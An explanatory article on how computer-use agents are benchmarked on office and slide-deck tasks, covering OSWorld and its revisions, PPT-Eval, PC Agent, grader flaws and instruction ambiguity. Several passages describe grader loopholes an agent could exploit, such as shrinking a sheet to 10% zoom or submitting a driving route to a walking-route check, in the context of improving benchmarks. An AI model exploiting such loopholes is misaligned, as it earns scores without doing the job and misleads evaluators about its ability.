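# Evaluating Computer-Use Agents on Office Tasks: Slide Decks, Cross-Application Work and Benchmark Design

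## What is a computer-use agent, and how is it tested?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A person types a request in ordinary language, such as filling in a spreadsheet or making a slide deck, and the agent carries it out through the same windows, menus and buttons (the graphical interface) that the person would use. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, decides what to do. XLANG Lab, a University of Hong Kong research group that builds tests for these agents, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex among the commercial examples in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

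An agent that uses the graphical interface needs no special access to a program's internals, so in principle it can use any program a person can. But it has to find each button by its position on the screen. *PC Agent* (2024), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University study of an agent that makes PowerPoint presentations, notes that a slightly misplaced click can open the wrong page or trigger an unintended action, and that agents of the time rarely recovered from these mistakes.

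Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. OSWorld, first released in April 2024, is a popular benchmark for desktop work.

### The agent's loop

The agent receives a screenshot, its model decides what to do next, a program turns that decision into mouse or keyboard input, and a new screenshot shows the result. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the round limit.

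*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step with incomplete information. At time $t$, the computer is in state $s_t$, which includes every open window, file and setting. The agent gets an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, and the computer moves to state $s_{t+1}$. At the end, a reward function assigns a number from 0 to 1.

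Partial observability matters in practice because a screenshot of a presentation program shows only one slide and a few thumbnails, and the agent has to scroll to see the rest of the deck. Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their names and positions. In their first experiments, Xie and colleagues also limited each model's memory to its three most recent observations and actions.

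*ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, includes a recorded example of this loop. The user wants LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint, to save automatically every three minutes. The model receives a screenshot, writes one sentence about opening the Tools menu, and requests a left click at coordinates (251, 68). The next screenshot shows the open menu, and the model requests a click on "Options" at (268, 467).

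The set of possible actions is short. PC Agent's designers based theirs on OSWorld's, and the two lists largely agree:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Click, right-click, double-click | Uses a mouse button at given coordinates |
| Drag | Moves the mouse to given coordinates with the button held down |
| Scroll | Moves the contents of a window up or down |
| Press a key | Presses and releases one key, such as Enter |
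| Key combination | Presses keys together, such as Ctrl+C to copy |
| Type text | Enters a string at the cursor |
| Wait | Gives a slow program time to respond |
| Done | Declares the task finished |
| Fail | Declares the task impossible |

An action is one such operation. A step is one turn of the loop, in which the agent observes, decides and acts. A step often holds a single action, but it can hold more. In OSWorld, for example, the model writes its actions as Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, so a single step can use a programming loop to make twenty key presses. Studies differ in whether they count actions or steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

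### One task from start to finish

One OSWorld task reads, in full, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." *PC Agent* cites duplicating slides as typical of the basic operations that existing benchmarks test.

Before the agent starts, the benchmark's software prepares a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated inside another one. A mistake inside the virtual machine cannot damage the real computer. The software restores the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its exact state, so that every attempt begins from the same place. It then downloads and opens whatever a configuration file specifies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, shows that the agent starts this task on the Ubuntu operating system with a presentation already open in Impress.

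From there an agent might proceed like this:

1. It scrolls down the panel of thumbnails until the end of the deck comes into view.
2. It clicks the second-to-last slide.
3. It opens the Slide menu.
4. It clicks "Duplicate Slide".
5. It does the same for the last slide.
6. It checks the thumbnails in a new screenshot and declares the task done.

Even this instruction allows two different results. According to LibreOffice's *Duplicate Slide* help page, the command puts the copy directly after the current slide. Call the last two slides A and B. An agent that follows the list above ends with A, A, B, B, while one that copies both slides and pastes them at the end of the deck gets A, B, A, B. A grader that accepts only one of these orders would mark the other wrong.

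The grader scores the result, and in OSWorld it is a program. A copy of OSWorld's task files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows how the grader works for one spreadsheet task. After the agent stops, a script brings the spreadsheet window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S, so the agent doesn't fail just because it didn't save. The script then fetches the file and compares it with a reference copy. Among other things, it checks that cell A1 has the right title in bold white letters on blue. In a deck task built the same way, the script would save the presentation, fetch it and compare its slides with those of a reference deck.

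Epoch AI stresses that only this final state counts. An agent that opens three wrong menus before finding the right one gets the same mark as an agent that goes straight there. An agent can also replace much of the clicking with a short program that edits the file, and it still gets the same mark.

### The parts of a benchmark

The slide task has all the parts that define a benchmark of this kind: a set of tasks, an environment, the tools the agent may use, a step budget, a grader and a reported metric. Two results are comparable only if all of these are the same or nearly the same.

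The tasks in OSWorld came from help forums, tutorials, videos and its creators' daily experience. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing them. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve several applications and 47 use only Impress. Thirty of the Impress tasks came from earlier benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten steps, and considers them typically part of a larger activity.

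Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature the program lacks. In one, the user wants to convert a raw image to JPEG in the image editor GIMP. The correct response to these tasks is to declare failure. Including them makes the benchmark more realistic, but it also rewards giving up, and Xie and colleagues noticed that some of their agents gave up very readily.

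The environment is the computer and everything on it. OSWorld has 302 different starting states, designed so that agents begin in the middle of somebody's work, with files open and windows arranged. The internet is harder to control. By Epoch AI's count, about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, and a task can become harder or impossible when a site changes its layout.

Tests differ in the tools they allow, from a mouse and keyboard alone to ready-made commands for particular programs. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), an extension of the OSWorld benchmark, adds 158 such commands, including one that creates a new sheet in a spreadsheet. The same instructions can be quite a different task for an agent with these commands than for one without them.

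The step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take in one attempt. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, which they judged enough for most tasks, while the instructions in the Hugging Face copy allow 200. The budget greatly affects the success rate, so a rate quoted without it is hard to interpret. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model working only through the screen, completed 30.2% of tasks with 15 steps and 40.1% with 50.

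Writing the graders was the laborious part of building OSWorld. The benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions, and writing and checking the evaluation for a single task took about two hours on average. Even so, some graders are too lenient and others too strict. In one task, a user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too large and wants to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. In another, a user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires the time to be set to noon, which the user never mentioned. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate it considers ordinary for AI benchmarks.

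Finally, the metric combines many marks into one number. The success rate is the share of tasks completed in full. A partial score is the average credit per task when incomplete work earns a fraction. The two can differ widely. If an agent satisfies 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checks, the task adds nothing to the success rate but contributes 0.96 of a point toward the partial score.

### Recorded demonstrations are something else

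Papers on computer-use agents often place interactive benchmarks like OSWorld beside datasets of recorded human demonstrations, sometimes in the same table. Both contain instructions, screenshots and actions, but only the interactive benchmarks include a computer that responds to the agent's actions.

*PC Agent* makes such recordings with a program called PC Tracker, which runs in the background while a person works. It stores each action with a screenshot from about a tenth of a second earlier, because people look at the screen before they act. It also merges related key presses into one typing action. Typing "Hello", for example, may take nine key presses, including those for the capital letter and a corrected typo, but is stored as one action. The project collected 133 of these trajectories and used them to train its agent.

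The natural use for demonstrations, which are recordings of people using computers, is to train agents. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA, two leading systems with published methods, mainly to large amounts of this data.

Researchers can also test a model on recordings of a person doing a task. They show it a stored screenshot and check whether its next action matches the person's. These tests are cheap to run, and no website can change partway through. Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes a single correct solution. Suppose the person who recorded the slide task used the Slide menu. A model that copies and pastes instead loses credit at its first key press, even though its deck would have been fine. The model also can't make a mistake, notice it and undo it, because the next screenshot always comes from the person's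 recording.

The difference also explains why OSWorld has only 369 tasks, while Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks, has 2,350 and OmniAct, which covers desktop and web, has 9,802. Every OSWorld task needs a prepared starting state and a program that checks the outcome. Neither of the larger collections comes with such a program.

### The versions of OSWorld

The name OSWorld covers an original benchmark, a revision of it, and a later benchmark with entirely different tasks.

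| Name | Released | Tasks | Median time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369, of which evaluators usually run 361 | About 2 minutes |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | The same set, with repairs | No new measurement |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 108 new tasks | About 1.6 hours |

The two task totals for the original *OSWorld* differ because eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. XLANG Lab allows evaluators to configure those eight by hand or leave them out, according to its *OSWorld* page.

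The original also reports the human success rate that most later work cites, about 72%. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used these particular programs before, and some of their failures probably reflect vague instructions or broken graders. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an experienced office worker could do, and an agent that exceeds it has not necessarily overtaken one.

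By mid-2025, users of the benchmark had reported around 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent two months on repairs. Some graders had rejected valid work. For example, one task calls for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and a person could reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone. The revised benchmark accepts several answers in cases like this.

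XLANG Lab and Epoch AI give different accounts of how much the revision changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mainly changed the graders and altered task descriptions only when necessary. Epoch AI found that the July release also updated most of the instructions, and that about another 10% had changed since. On either account, scores from 2024 and 2026 come from somewhat different tests. The repairs may explain part of the steep rise in scores between those years, though Epoch AI also credits real improvement in the agents. Many authors add to the confusion by running the revised version and still calling it "OSWorld". The 72% human figure dates from before the repairs.

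OSWorld 2.0 is a separate, harder benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Its tasks are whole workflows. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading receipts, tracing an order through email and bank records, and asking the user about an inconsistency. The designers host 31 imitation services, including email, banking and team chat, to avoid the problems with live websites. New messages can arrive while the agent works, and a simulated user answers questions from a fixed set of information.

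Scoring also changed. Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, and the headline metric counts a task only when every checkpoint passes. The paper reports the partial score beside it. Agents run under budgets of 150, 300 or 500 steps. The paper calls its predecessor "OSWorld 1.0" and describes the old scoring as pass or fail, although the reward function that Xie and colleagues defined in 2024 already allowed fractional scores for partly achieved goals.

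## Why test agents on slide decks, and how are tasks chosen?

Presentations are a small part of OSWorld, but other researchers have built whole evaluations around them. An early example is *PC Agent*, which Yanheng He and seven colleagues published in December 2024. Their agent uses one model to choose the next action from what is on the screen and another to locate the exact spot to click. The team trained the first model on recordings of people using PowerPoint and Chrome, then had the agent make presentations.

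He and colleagues chose presentations as the task for two reasons. Making them is common office work, so automating it could save people a lot of effort. It also requires coordination between programs, especially when a good deck calls for web research.

They also thought existing benchmarks were too basic. The paper separates "tasks", such as searching the web or copying a file, from "work", such as writing a report, editing a video or making a presentation. Work takes many steps across several programs, many decisions and some taste. They argue that benchmarks like OSWorld mostly cover tasks. A script can check whether an agent has duplicated two slides, but a whole deck is harder to grade, because two good decks on the same subject can look completely different and people will disagree about which is better.

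Eighteen months later, *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) described much the same gap. It reports that general desktop benchmarks have few or no presentation tasks. PPTC, a 2024 benchmark, has models change slides only through a programming library, which prevents them from using animations, transitions and many design features. SlidesBench has models make single slides from a text description. The paper's own benchmark, PPT-Eval, has 120 tasks in the web version of PowerPoint and scores them with rubrics that give partial credit.

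Their reasons for using slides overlap with He's but differ in emphasis. A slide can hold text, pictures, tables, charts, icons and animations, so an agent has to handle all of them. Many requests also have several good answers. For example, if a user wants a new title for a slide about lions, "The King of the Jungle" and "The Great Cat" might both work. Finally, they argue that most real presentation work consists of editing existing decks.

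The case for testing agents on slide decks is stronger than the figures used to support it. Gandhi and colleagues report that 28.7% of business leaders spend five or more hours a week creating slides, and that employees spend over 10% of their working time on presentations. Both figures come from a blog post by Buffalo 7, a presentation design agency. The claim that people mostly reuse old decks rests on blog posts by Venngage and SlideUpLift, which sell design tools and slide templates. These firms profit when customers believe that slides take up much of their time. Office workers clearly make a lot of slides, but estimating the hours an agent could save would require better data.

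### How much of office work a deck covers

The best argument for treating slide decks as a sample of office work is that they contain many kinds of content. An agent that can sort a table, replace a picture and match a font in PowerPoint has skills it can use in a word processor or a spreadsheet.

Plenty of office work has no visual product, though. *OSWorld 2.0* maps its tasks to groups of occupations and weights the groups by total wages. Document preparation has the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. Decks are only one part of document preparation. OfficeBench, a 2024 benchmark built around Word, Excel, email and calendars, has no presentation tasks.

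The choice of tasks can also change which agent looks better. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that demand precise layout or geometry, GPT-5.5 had an average partial score of 51.2%, against 43.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the tasks where the agent should notice a problem and ask the user about it, Opus led by 52.0% to 43.1%. Only six tasks are of this type, so the size of Opus's lead means little. Still, a test made up entirely of slide layout would probably have favoured GPT-5.5, and could have misled an office manager who mostly wanted help with incomplete paperwork.

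Editing a single deck also leaves out some of what makes office work difficult. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent is recording purchase orders when a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget again. An agent recolouring a slide doesn't face changes like these. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that many people's workflows span several programs and suggest new benchmarks for them. A single-program deck score is hard to defend as a measure of correspondence or bookkeeping, but it's reasonable evidence about other work that produces documents whose appearance matters.

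### Making a deck and editing one

An agent that starts with a blank presentation controls everything in it, so it can put a title and a text box on every slide and avoid any feature it handles badly. It also can't damage anyone else's work.

Editing removes that freedom. In one PPT-Eval task, the agent must add a purple box labelled "Proc 3" next to the existing process boxes on slide 8. The instruction specifies only the label, colour and rough position, so the agent has to work out the other details from the deck. To do this well, it has to find the existing boxes, match their size and lettering, align the new box with them and leave the rest of the slide unchanged.

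An edit also has to preserve a deck's story and look from one slide to the next, as *ACE* (2026), a paper on a slide-editing agent, points out. A new heading can be good on its own and still clash with the headings on the surrounding slides. *EditPPT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this directly. For each edit, it specifies which shapes the agent should change, which it may change and which it must not touch. An agent that makes the requested change but also moves a logo it must not touch would fail the last of these checks.

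In *PPTArena*, Ofengenden, Man and colleagues (2025) also chose to test editing rather than generation. Their benchmark has 100 decks with more than 1,300 edits across 2,125 slides, including changes to charts, animations and master styles, which control the appearance of many slides at once. Every agent they tested struggled with long edits that affect a whole document. Their own agent, which plans its edits and checks each result, beat other strong agents by more than 10 percentage points on edits that combine several changes, depend on layout or span several slides.

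Creating a deck requires deciding what it should say, how many slides it needs and what order they go in. An agent could be good at this but careless when editing other people's files, or the reverse. Creating and editing share many basic operations, such as inserting a text box or pasting a picture, but a high score on one doesn't establish much about the other.

Filling in a template falls between creating a deck from scratch and editing an existing one, and it is probably closer to what many companies want. The PC Agent paper tested a version of this task by giving its agent a fixed poster template and having it make posters about Turing Award winners. The agent had to find a picture and put the right content in the right place. With a template, the agent can't choose an easy design, but it also doesn't have to work out the conventions of a long deck that several people have already edited.

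### Testing an agent on its speciality

Another reason He et al. did not use general benchmarks was that their agent specialised in PowerPoint, so they considered a general test of it "both insufficient and inappropriate".

Testing the agent on slide decks is fair up to a point, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn to make decks from a small number of recordings of people making them. But the same team chose the skill, collected the recordings and picked the test cases. The result can therefore show that this kind of training works for this kind of job, but not that the agent is better at using computers in general. A comparison with general-purpose agents would partly measure which agents had been trained on the task.

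OSWorld's Impress tasks could have served as an outside check on PC Agent. They wouldn't have measured the quality of a whole deck, but they could have shown whether the agent handled small edits that its designers hadn't picked. However, PC Agent's recordings came from Windows computers, while OSWorld uses LibreOffice on Ubuntu, so the agent might have failed only because the menus were unfamiliar.

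There are some hints of wider ability. The paper describes the agent's web browsing as adequate, although little of the training data involved Chrome. *PC Agent*'s project page has four demonstrations: two decks, a set of posters and a website that the agent builds with Claude's help. Only the website is far from the training material. Because the designers chose the demonstrations, it shows that the agent can sometimes do such work, but not how often.

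### How PPT-Eval chose its 120 tasks

Gandhi and colleagues used a model to suggest tasks and people to choose among them. The process went like this:

1. The team took 12 openly licensed decks from the Internet Archive, an online library. Together they have 404 slides, on subjects from parasitic worms to aircraft.
2. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet explored each deck for up to 35 steps. It had an extra command for recording task ideas, and its prompt asked for a variety of things that real users would want.
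3. This produced 471 candidates. Six annotators cut them to 10 per deck, looking for tasks that an agent could complete, that software could grade and that weren't too similar to one another.
4. The annotators then reworded more than 31% of the surviving tasks.

They sorted the tasks by the effort a person would need:

| Band | Estimated effort | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At most 5 steps or 1 minute | 51 | Centre the title on slide 4 |
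| Medium | About 5–10 steps or 2–5 minutes | 39 | Sort a table of eye conditions alphabetically by type |
| Hard | At least 10 steps or 5 minutes | 30 | Replace a diagram with a simpler flowchart of how a browser and a web server communicate |

These difficulty bands are estimates, but human results support them reasonably well. Five people who hadn't helped build the benchmark completed 88% of the easy tasks, 78% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones. The annotators' instructions called for three easy, four medium and three hard tasks per deck, or 36, 48 and 36 in total. The final set has 15 more easy tasks than planned, so an overall success rate gives small edits more weight than the designers intended.

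Gandhi and colleagues justify the benchmark partly by citing business users and lost customers, but most of the 12 decks look like lectures or class presentations, judging by their titles. Their topics include when to prescribe glasses for children, the accounting equation and pre-colonial Filipino culture. A sales deck in a strict company template would pose somewhat different problems.

Claude 4 Sonnet is also among the models the benchmark tests. A task that it didn't propose, or couldn't find within 35 steps, had little chance of being included. This might favour Claude if it tends to propose tasks it can do, or it might make no difference, since proposing a flowchart is much easier than drawing one. The annotators' choices and revisions reduce the risk of favouring Claude but don't remove it.

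The need to grade automatically creates a more general bias. The agent's instructions were to leave out tasks that scripts and models couldn't check from the file and images of its slides, which excluded anything about audio or video. The annotators later applied a similar filter. A realistic request such as "Make this talk more persuasive" would be a poor candidate under these rules. The rules therefore favour less open-ended tasks, even though researchers chose slides partly because the work is open-ended.

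### How OSWorld 2.0 found its workflows

A two-minute editing task is easy to find by looking at a slide deck. OSWorld 2.0 needed whole workflows, many of them more than an hour long, and these are hard to find. Companies seldom publish them because they involve private data or in-house software. Published material tends to be beginners' tutorials and questions about isolated problems.

About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of annotators trained by the team. An annotator first learned a field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading the official documentation and trying out the software. The annotator then drafted a task based on a Reddit discussion, a tutorial or their own work. The draft had to include the instruction, the input files and the expected final state. A second annotator checked it for ambiguity, overlap with other tasks and anything that would make the task impossible.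 The team revised or threw out drafts that failed this check. The annotator who proposed a task also built its files, starting environment and grader.

The team tried three other sources, each of which contributed only a small fraction of the tasks:

- Interviews with practitioners produced good candidates but cost too much to do at scale.
- Questionnaires were quick to send out. But respondents had trouble judging how complex a task should be, and they rarely answered the follow-up questions needed to fill in missing context.
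- Proposals from a language model arrived quickly and in large numbers. Many had unrealistic input files or strung together operations that had nothing to do with each other. Others overlooked alternative solutions, which left room for an agent to score points without doing the job.

The last finding seems to conflict with PPT-Eval, which began with 471 proposals from Claude. I think the difference is mainly that PPT-Eval's tasks were smaller and started from existing files. Claude was given a real deck and suggested short changes to it. For an expense claim workflow, a model has to generate all the receipts, bank records and emails, and they have to agree with each other. PPT-Eval's annotators also rejected about three of every four proposals.

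Once an OSWorld 2.0 task was ready, a coding agent wrote tests for its grader. Two annotators then independently did the whole task, and several leading agents attempted it. The agents' attempts turned up solutions that the task's creator hadn't expected. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could submit a driving route and get full marks. The team also looked for graders that rejected correct work, such as over a harmless difference in formatting. It removed tasks that remained ambiguous or impossible.

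This process takes much more work than PPT-Eval's, and it suits longer tasks. Its main weakness is that most of the workflows come from people who studied a profession for the project. Someone who learned insurance claims from tutorials may miss the shortcuts and odd habits of a person who files them every day. The interviews could have supplied that knowledge, but they were expensive compared with the rest of the process.

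### The wording is part of the test

PC Agent's designers found that the agent did better when they wrote their requests out at length. Brief descriptions often led it to quick, superficial solutions. As an example, they show a brief and a detailed description of the same task, making a poster about the computer scientist Alan J. Perlis. The finding rests on their observations, as the paper gives no success rates for the two styles.

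An appendix contains one of the detailed prompts, a little over 200 words describing a five-slide deck about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models. The prompt specifies the template, the title of every slide, the eight names that belong in the subtitle, and all of the body text. It also specifies which picture to search for in Chrome and where to paste it.

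That leaves the agent with no writing to do and no decisions about structure. It still has to operate two programs correctly over a long stretch, which was a serious test in 2024. But the prompt already contains most of the judgement that supposedly separates "work" from "tasks". He et al. acknowledge that an agent that needs such long instructions isn't very convenient, and suggest that future agents could infer requirements the user leaves out or ask about them.

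PPT-Eval's annotation guidelines also warned that rephrasing a task has a large effect on its difficulty. One instruction originally told the agent to sort a table by the values in its first column. The revised version tells it to sort by type of eye condition, so the agent must work out which column that is. Another task was changed because it was impossible as proposed. It involved tinting a figure blue, but PowerPoint's web version can't recolour a figure directly, so the new instruction tells the agent to lay a partly transparent shape over it. This counts as a hard task, and part of its difficulty comes from that limitation of the web version.

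Sometimes even people can't agree on what an instruction means. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the user wants to "align the first textbox" to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group, so "the first textbox" might be the top one or the whole group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that it meant the text inside the top box.

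The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for a type of document were less likely to find its instructions ambiguous. Guessing correctly what an instruction means is therefore an office skill, and an assistant should have it. It is separate from the skill of operating the software, so an agent could move text boxes flawlessly and still fail this task.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld tasks, because people completed 72% of them in the original study. I think that bound may be too low, because a person can guess right on an ambiguous task, as the second reviewer did, and the task then counts as completed.

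Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured the effect of wording directly. They rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the graders were looking for, while trying not to give the solution away. They ran each task three times with each version and averaged the success rates:

| Model | Original wording | Clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
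| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% |

All three improved, but by very different amounts. Claude's lead over GPT-5 fell from 12.6 percentage points to 5.0, so more than half of its lead on the original wording may have come from better guesses about what the graders wanted. The experiment doesn't fully settle this, because the rewriters worked from the grading scripts and may have added hints as well as clarifications.

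The same researchers let the agents retry failed tasks up to five times. When a simulated user explained what the agent had misunderstood, success rates rose to between 72.7% and 77.4%, and Kimi almost matched GPT-5. Retries without an explanation helped less. Kimi reached 62.3% without one and 72.7% with one. The simulated user could see how the grader had scored the attempt, so these scores aren't realistic for unaided work, but they suggest that many failures began with a misunderstanding that a short conversation could have cleared up.

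Benchmark designers can respond to ambiguity by making the instruction more specific or by accepting more answers. XLANG Lab did both in OSWorld. It tightened some instructions, for example by adding exact file formats and paths, and left others unchanged but had the grader accept more answers. If a user wants two data files joined and doesn't mention the header rows, any sensible treatment of them now gets full marks. Accepting more answers keeps the request realistic, but it requires anticipating all the sensible ones.

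OSWorld 2.0 leaves more for the agent to work out. Snorkel AI, a partner on the benchmark, says every task in the original OSWorld named the application to use, while some of the new ones don't. The claim about the original is exaggerated, because its request to duplicate two slides names no program, though the deck was already open on the screen. Agents can also ask the new benchmark's simulated user questions, but few tasks test whether they do so when they should.

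### Faulty tasks and changing text

Some tasks are so flawed that a better guess at the instructions wouldn't help. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, based on one reviewer who inspected every task and another who checked a random sample of the results. In one faulty task, the stored answer to a price calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't find. In a third, a user asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening the wrong page. The grader expects the agent to change the settings, although a written answer would be a natural response.

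Errors like these matter more as scores rise. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed the top system at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, a gap of about 15 tasks. If a tenth of the 361 tasks are faulty, that is about 36 tasks, more than enough to account for the difference. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. An agent can pass the price task only by giving the answer that Epoch AI considers wrong. Agents can still score above 90%, because some faulty graders are too lenient and the maintainers may have fixed other tasks since the review.

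Fixing the errors makes old and new scores harder to compare, and Epoch AI calls continual revision highly unusual for a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. The experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much wording alone can change scores, with a difference of 3 to 10 percentage points depending on the model. Their rewrite was more thorough than an ordinary round of corrections, so OSWorld's own revisions could well have a smaller effect.

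Leaving known errors in a benchmark is a poor alternative to revising it. XLANG Lab reports that before its 2025 repairs, research groups had begun using their own versions of the environment, and some had modified tasks to get higher scores. Few reported the errors they found, since they gained nothing by doing so. A shared revision at least gives everyone the same test, provided they state which version they ran. The published OSWorld 2.0 results all come from release v2026.06.24.

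## What does a deck demand across programs and the web?

Even a simple request can require more than one program. In one example from *PC Agent*, the user asks for a five-slide deck about "Attention Is All You Need" and supplies all the text. The agent needs only a picture for the second slide from the web, but to get it, the agent has to leave PowerPoint, search in Chrome, copy an image and come back.

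How well this goes depends partly on the agent's memory. At each step, PC Agent's planning model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a written record of its earlier reasoning and actions, but not the earlier screenshots. Once Chrome fills the screen, the written record is the model's only source of information about how much of the deck is done.

### Fetching one picture

The agent opens a blank white template, fills in the title slide and adds a second slide called "Overview". Then it opens Chrome and searches for "Transformer Attention Is All You Need". The long query helps because "transformer" alone would also bring up electrical equipment and toy robots. During the search, the agent has to remember that it is looking for a picture for slide 2 of a half-finished deck that is already open. It can also misjudge what is on the screen. In one example from the paper, the planning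 model tries to click an "Images" button that isn't there. The model that locates click targets reports the problem, and the planning model changes its plan.

Next, the agent has to choose a picture. The results might include the original paper's diagram, redrawn versions from blogs and slides from other people's talks. The instruction doesn't specify which is best, so the agent has to consider the slide's purpose and whether the picture will be legible. If the user might want to credit the source, the agent should also note the page's address before leaving. PC Agent's built-in check won't catch a poor choice, because it confirms only that a click will land on the intended target.

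The instruction is to copy the "source image", presumably so that the agent doesn't copy the small preview. Chrome's right-click menu has separate commands for copying an image and copying its address, so a slightly misplaced click can copy the address instead. The next screenshot will look the same either way because it doesn't show the clipboard. The agent also has to avoid copying anything else before it pastes. It could save the image as a file instead, but then it would have to remember the file's name and folder.

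When the agent switches windows, it should return to the open deck rather than start a new one, and make sure slide 2 is selected. Keystrokes go to the active window, so pressing Ctrl+V while Chrome is still in front won't put anything in the deck.

A copying mistake first becomes visible when the agent pastes. If a web address appears on the slide, the agent has to trace it to a click several steps earlier, undo the paste, go back to Chrome and try again.

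Even the right picture may be too large or cover the title, and then the agent has to drag it. *PC Agent* reports that dragging was especially hard. A button has a label and visible edges, but a drag may end at an empty point on the slide, which the agent can choose only by working out how the finished slide should look. The agent normally checks a click by looking up the name of the element at the chosen coordinates, which wouldn't help much with an empty point.

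Scrolling usually moves whichever pane is under the pointer, which in PowerPoint could be the slide or the column of thumbnails. The training recordings left out pointer movements for simplicity, and according to the paper, this limited the agent's scrolling.

After three more slides of text, the agent saves the deck and closes both programs. The instruction gives no file name or folder, so the agent has to choose them, and it has to save before it closes PowerPoint. At the end, the screen may show an empty desktop, as it did at the start. The planning model can then distinguish the end of the task from the start only by its written record.

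### What PC Agent could do in 2024

This deck belongs to the first of the paper's two case studies. The agent switched between PowerPoint and Chrome, made multi-slide decks with pictures, saved them to the desktop and closed the programs. Human evaluators judged that it could carry out sequences of up to 50 steps and produce usable decks. The paper includes a finished example but gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate for this case study, so it shows that an agent could do this work in December 2024 but not how reliably.

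The agent's mistakes had many causes, but it had trouble recovering from nearly all of them. The locating model could stop a click on a missing button, but not an accurate click on the wrong thing, and the agent often failed to recover after carrying out a bad plan. Poor recovery matters more when a task involves several programs, because a mistake made in Chrome may not show until the agent is back in PowerPoint, when Chrome's page is no longer in the screenshot.

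Later agents handle the mouse better, though dragging is still a weak point. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, divides 305 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and a model judge decides whether each step brings the agent closer to its current subgoal. All 14 models tested made progress less often when dragging or moving the pointer than when clicking. Claude Opus 4.7 made progress with 41.0% of its dragging and moving steps and 86.3% of its clicks. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached 74.3% and 92.5%, and 93.8% for scrolling. The judge is less reliable at recognising progress than at recognising a completed subgoal, so small differences between models mean little, but Opus 4.7's 45-point gap between clicking and dragging or moving is probably real.

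### Three demands under one name

Researchers often describe tasks like this as cross-application. The term can cover three demands:

- operating several interfaces, each with its own menus and shortcuts
- carrying information from one program to another
- reconciling sources that disagree

To make the Transformer deck, the agent has to use two interfaces and move one picture between them. It doesn't have to resolve any conflicting information, because the user has already written all the text. If the user also wanted the paper's citation count, the agent would find different totals on different websites and have to decide which to use.

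A task can involve several programs without any conflicting sources. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent prepares a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet with revenue and expense data and a chart, a written report with a table based on the spreadsheet, and a deck of at least five slides that includes the chart. The same figures have to appear in all three files. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, treats this kind of consistency as a general requirement when one assignment produces several results. But the instruction for the quarterly review gives no source for the figures, so the agent could invent them and would only have to resolve contradictions it had introduced itself.

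### How benchmarks count programs

OfficeBench, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, links several office programs but leaves out presentations, while their own PPT-Eval never leaves PowerPoint.

OSWorld and its successors do include tasks that combine decks with other programs. Their designers report the average number of programs per task, but they don't all count the same things:

| Benchmark | Average per task | What the figure includes |
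|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 1.35 or 1.34 | Separate counts by the designers of OSWorld 2.0 and OSWorld-Pro |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.44 | Desktop programs and self-hosted websites, including optional ones that agents chose to use |
| OSWorld-Pro | 3.45 | Different applications that a task requires |

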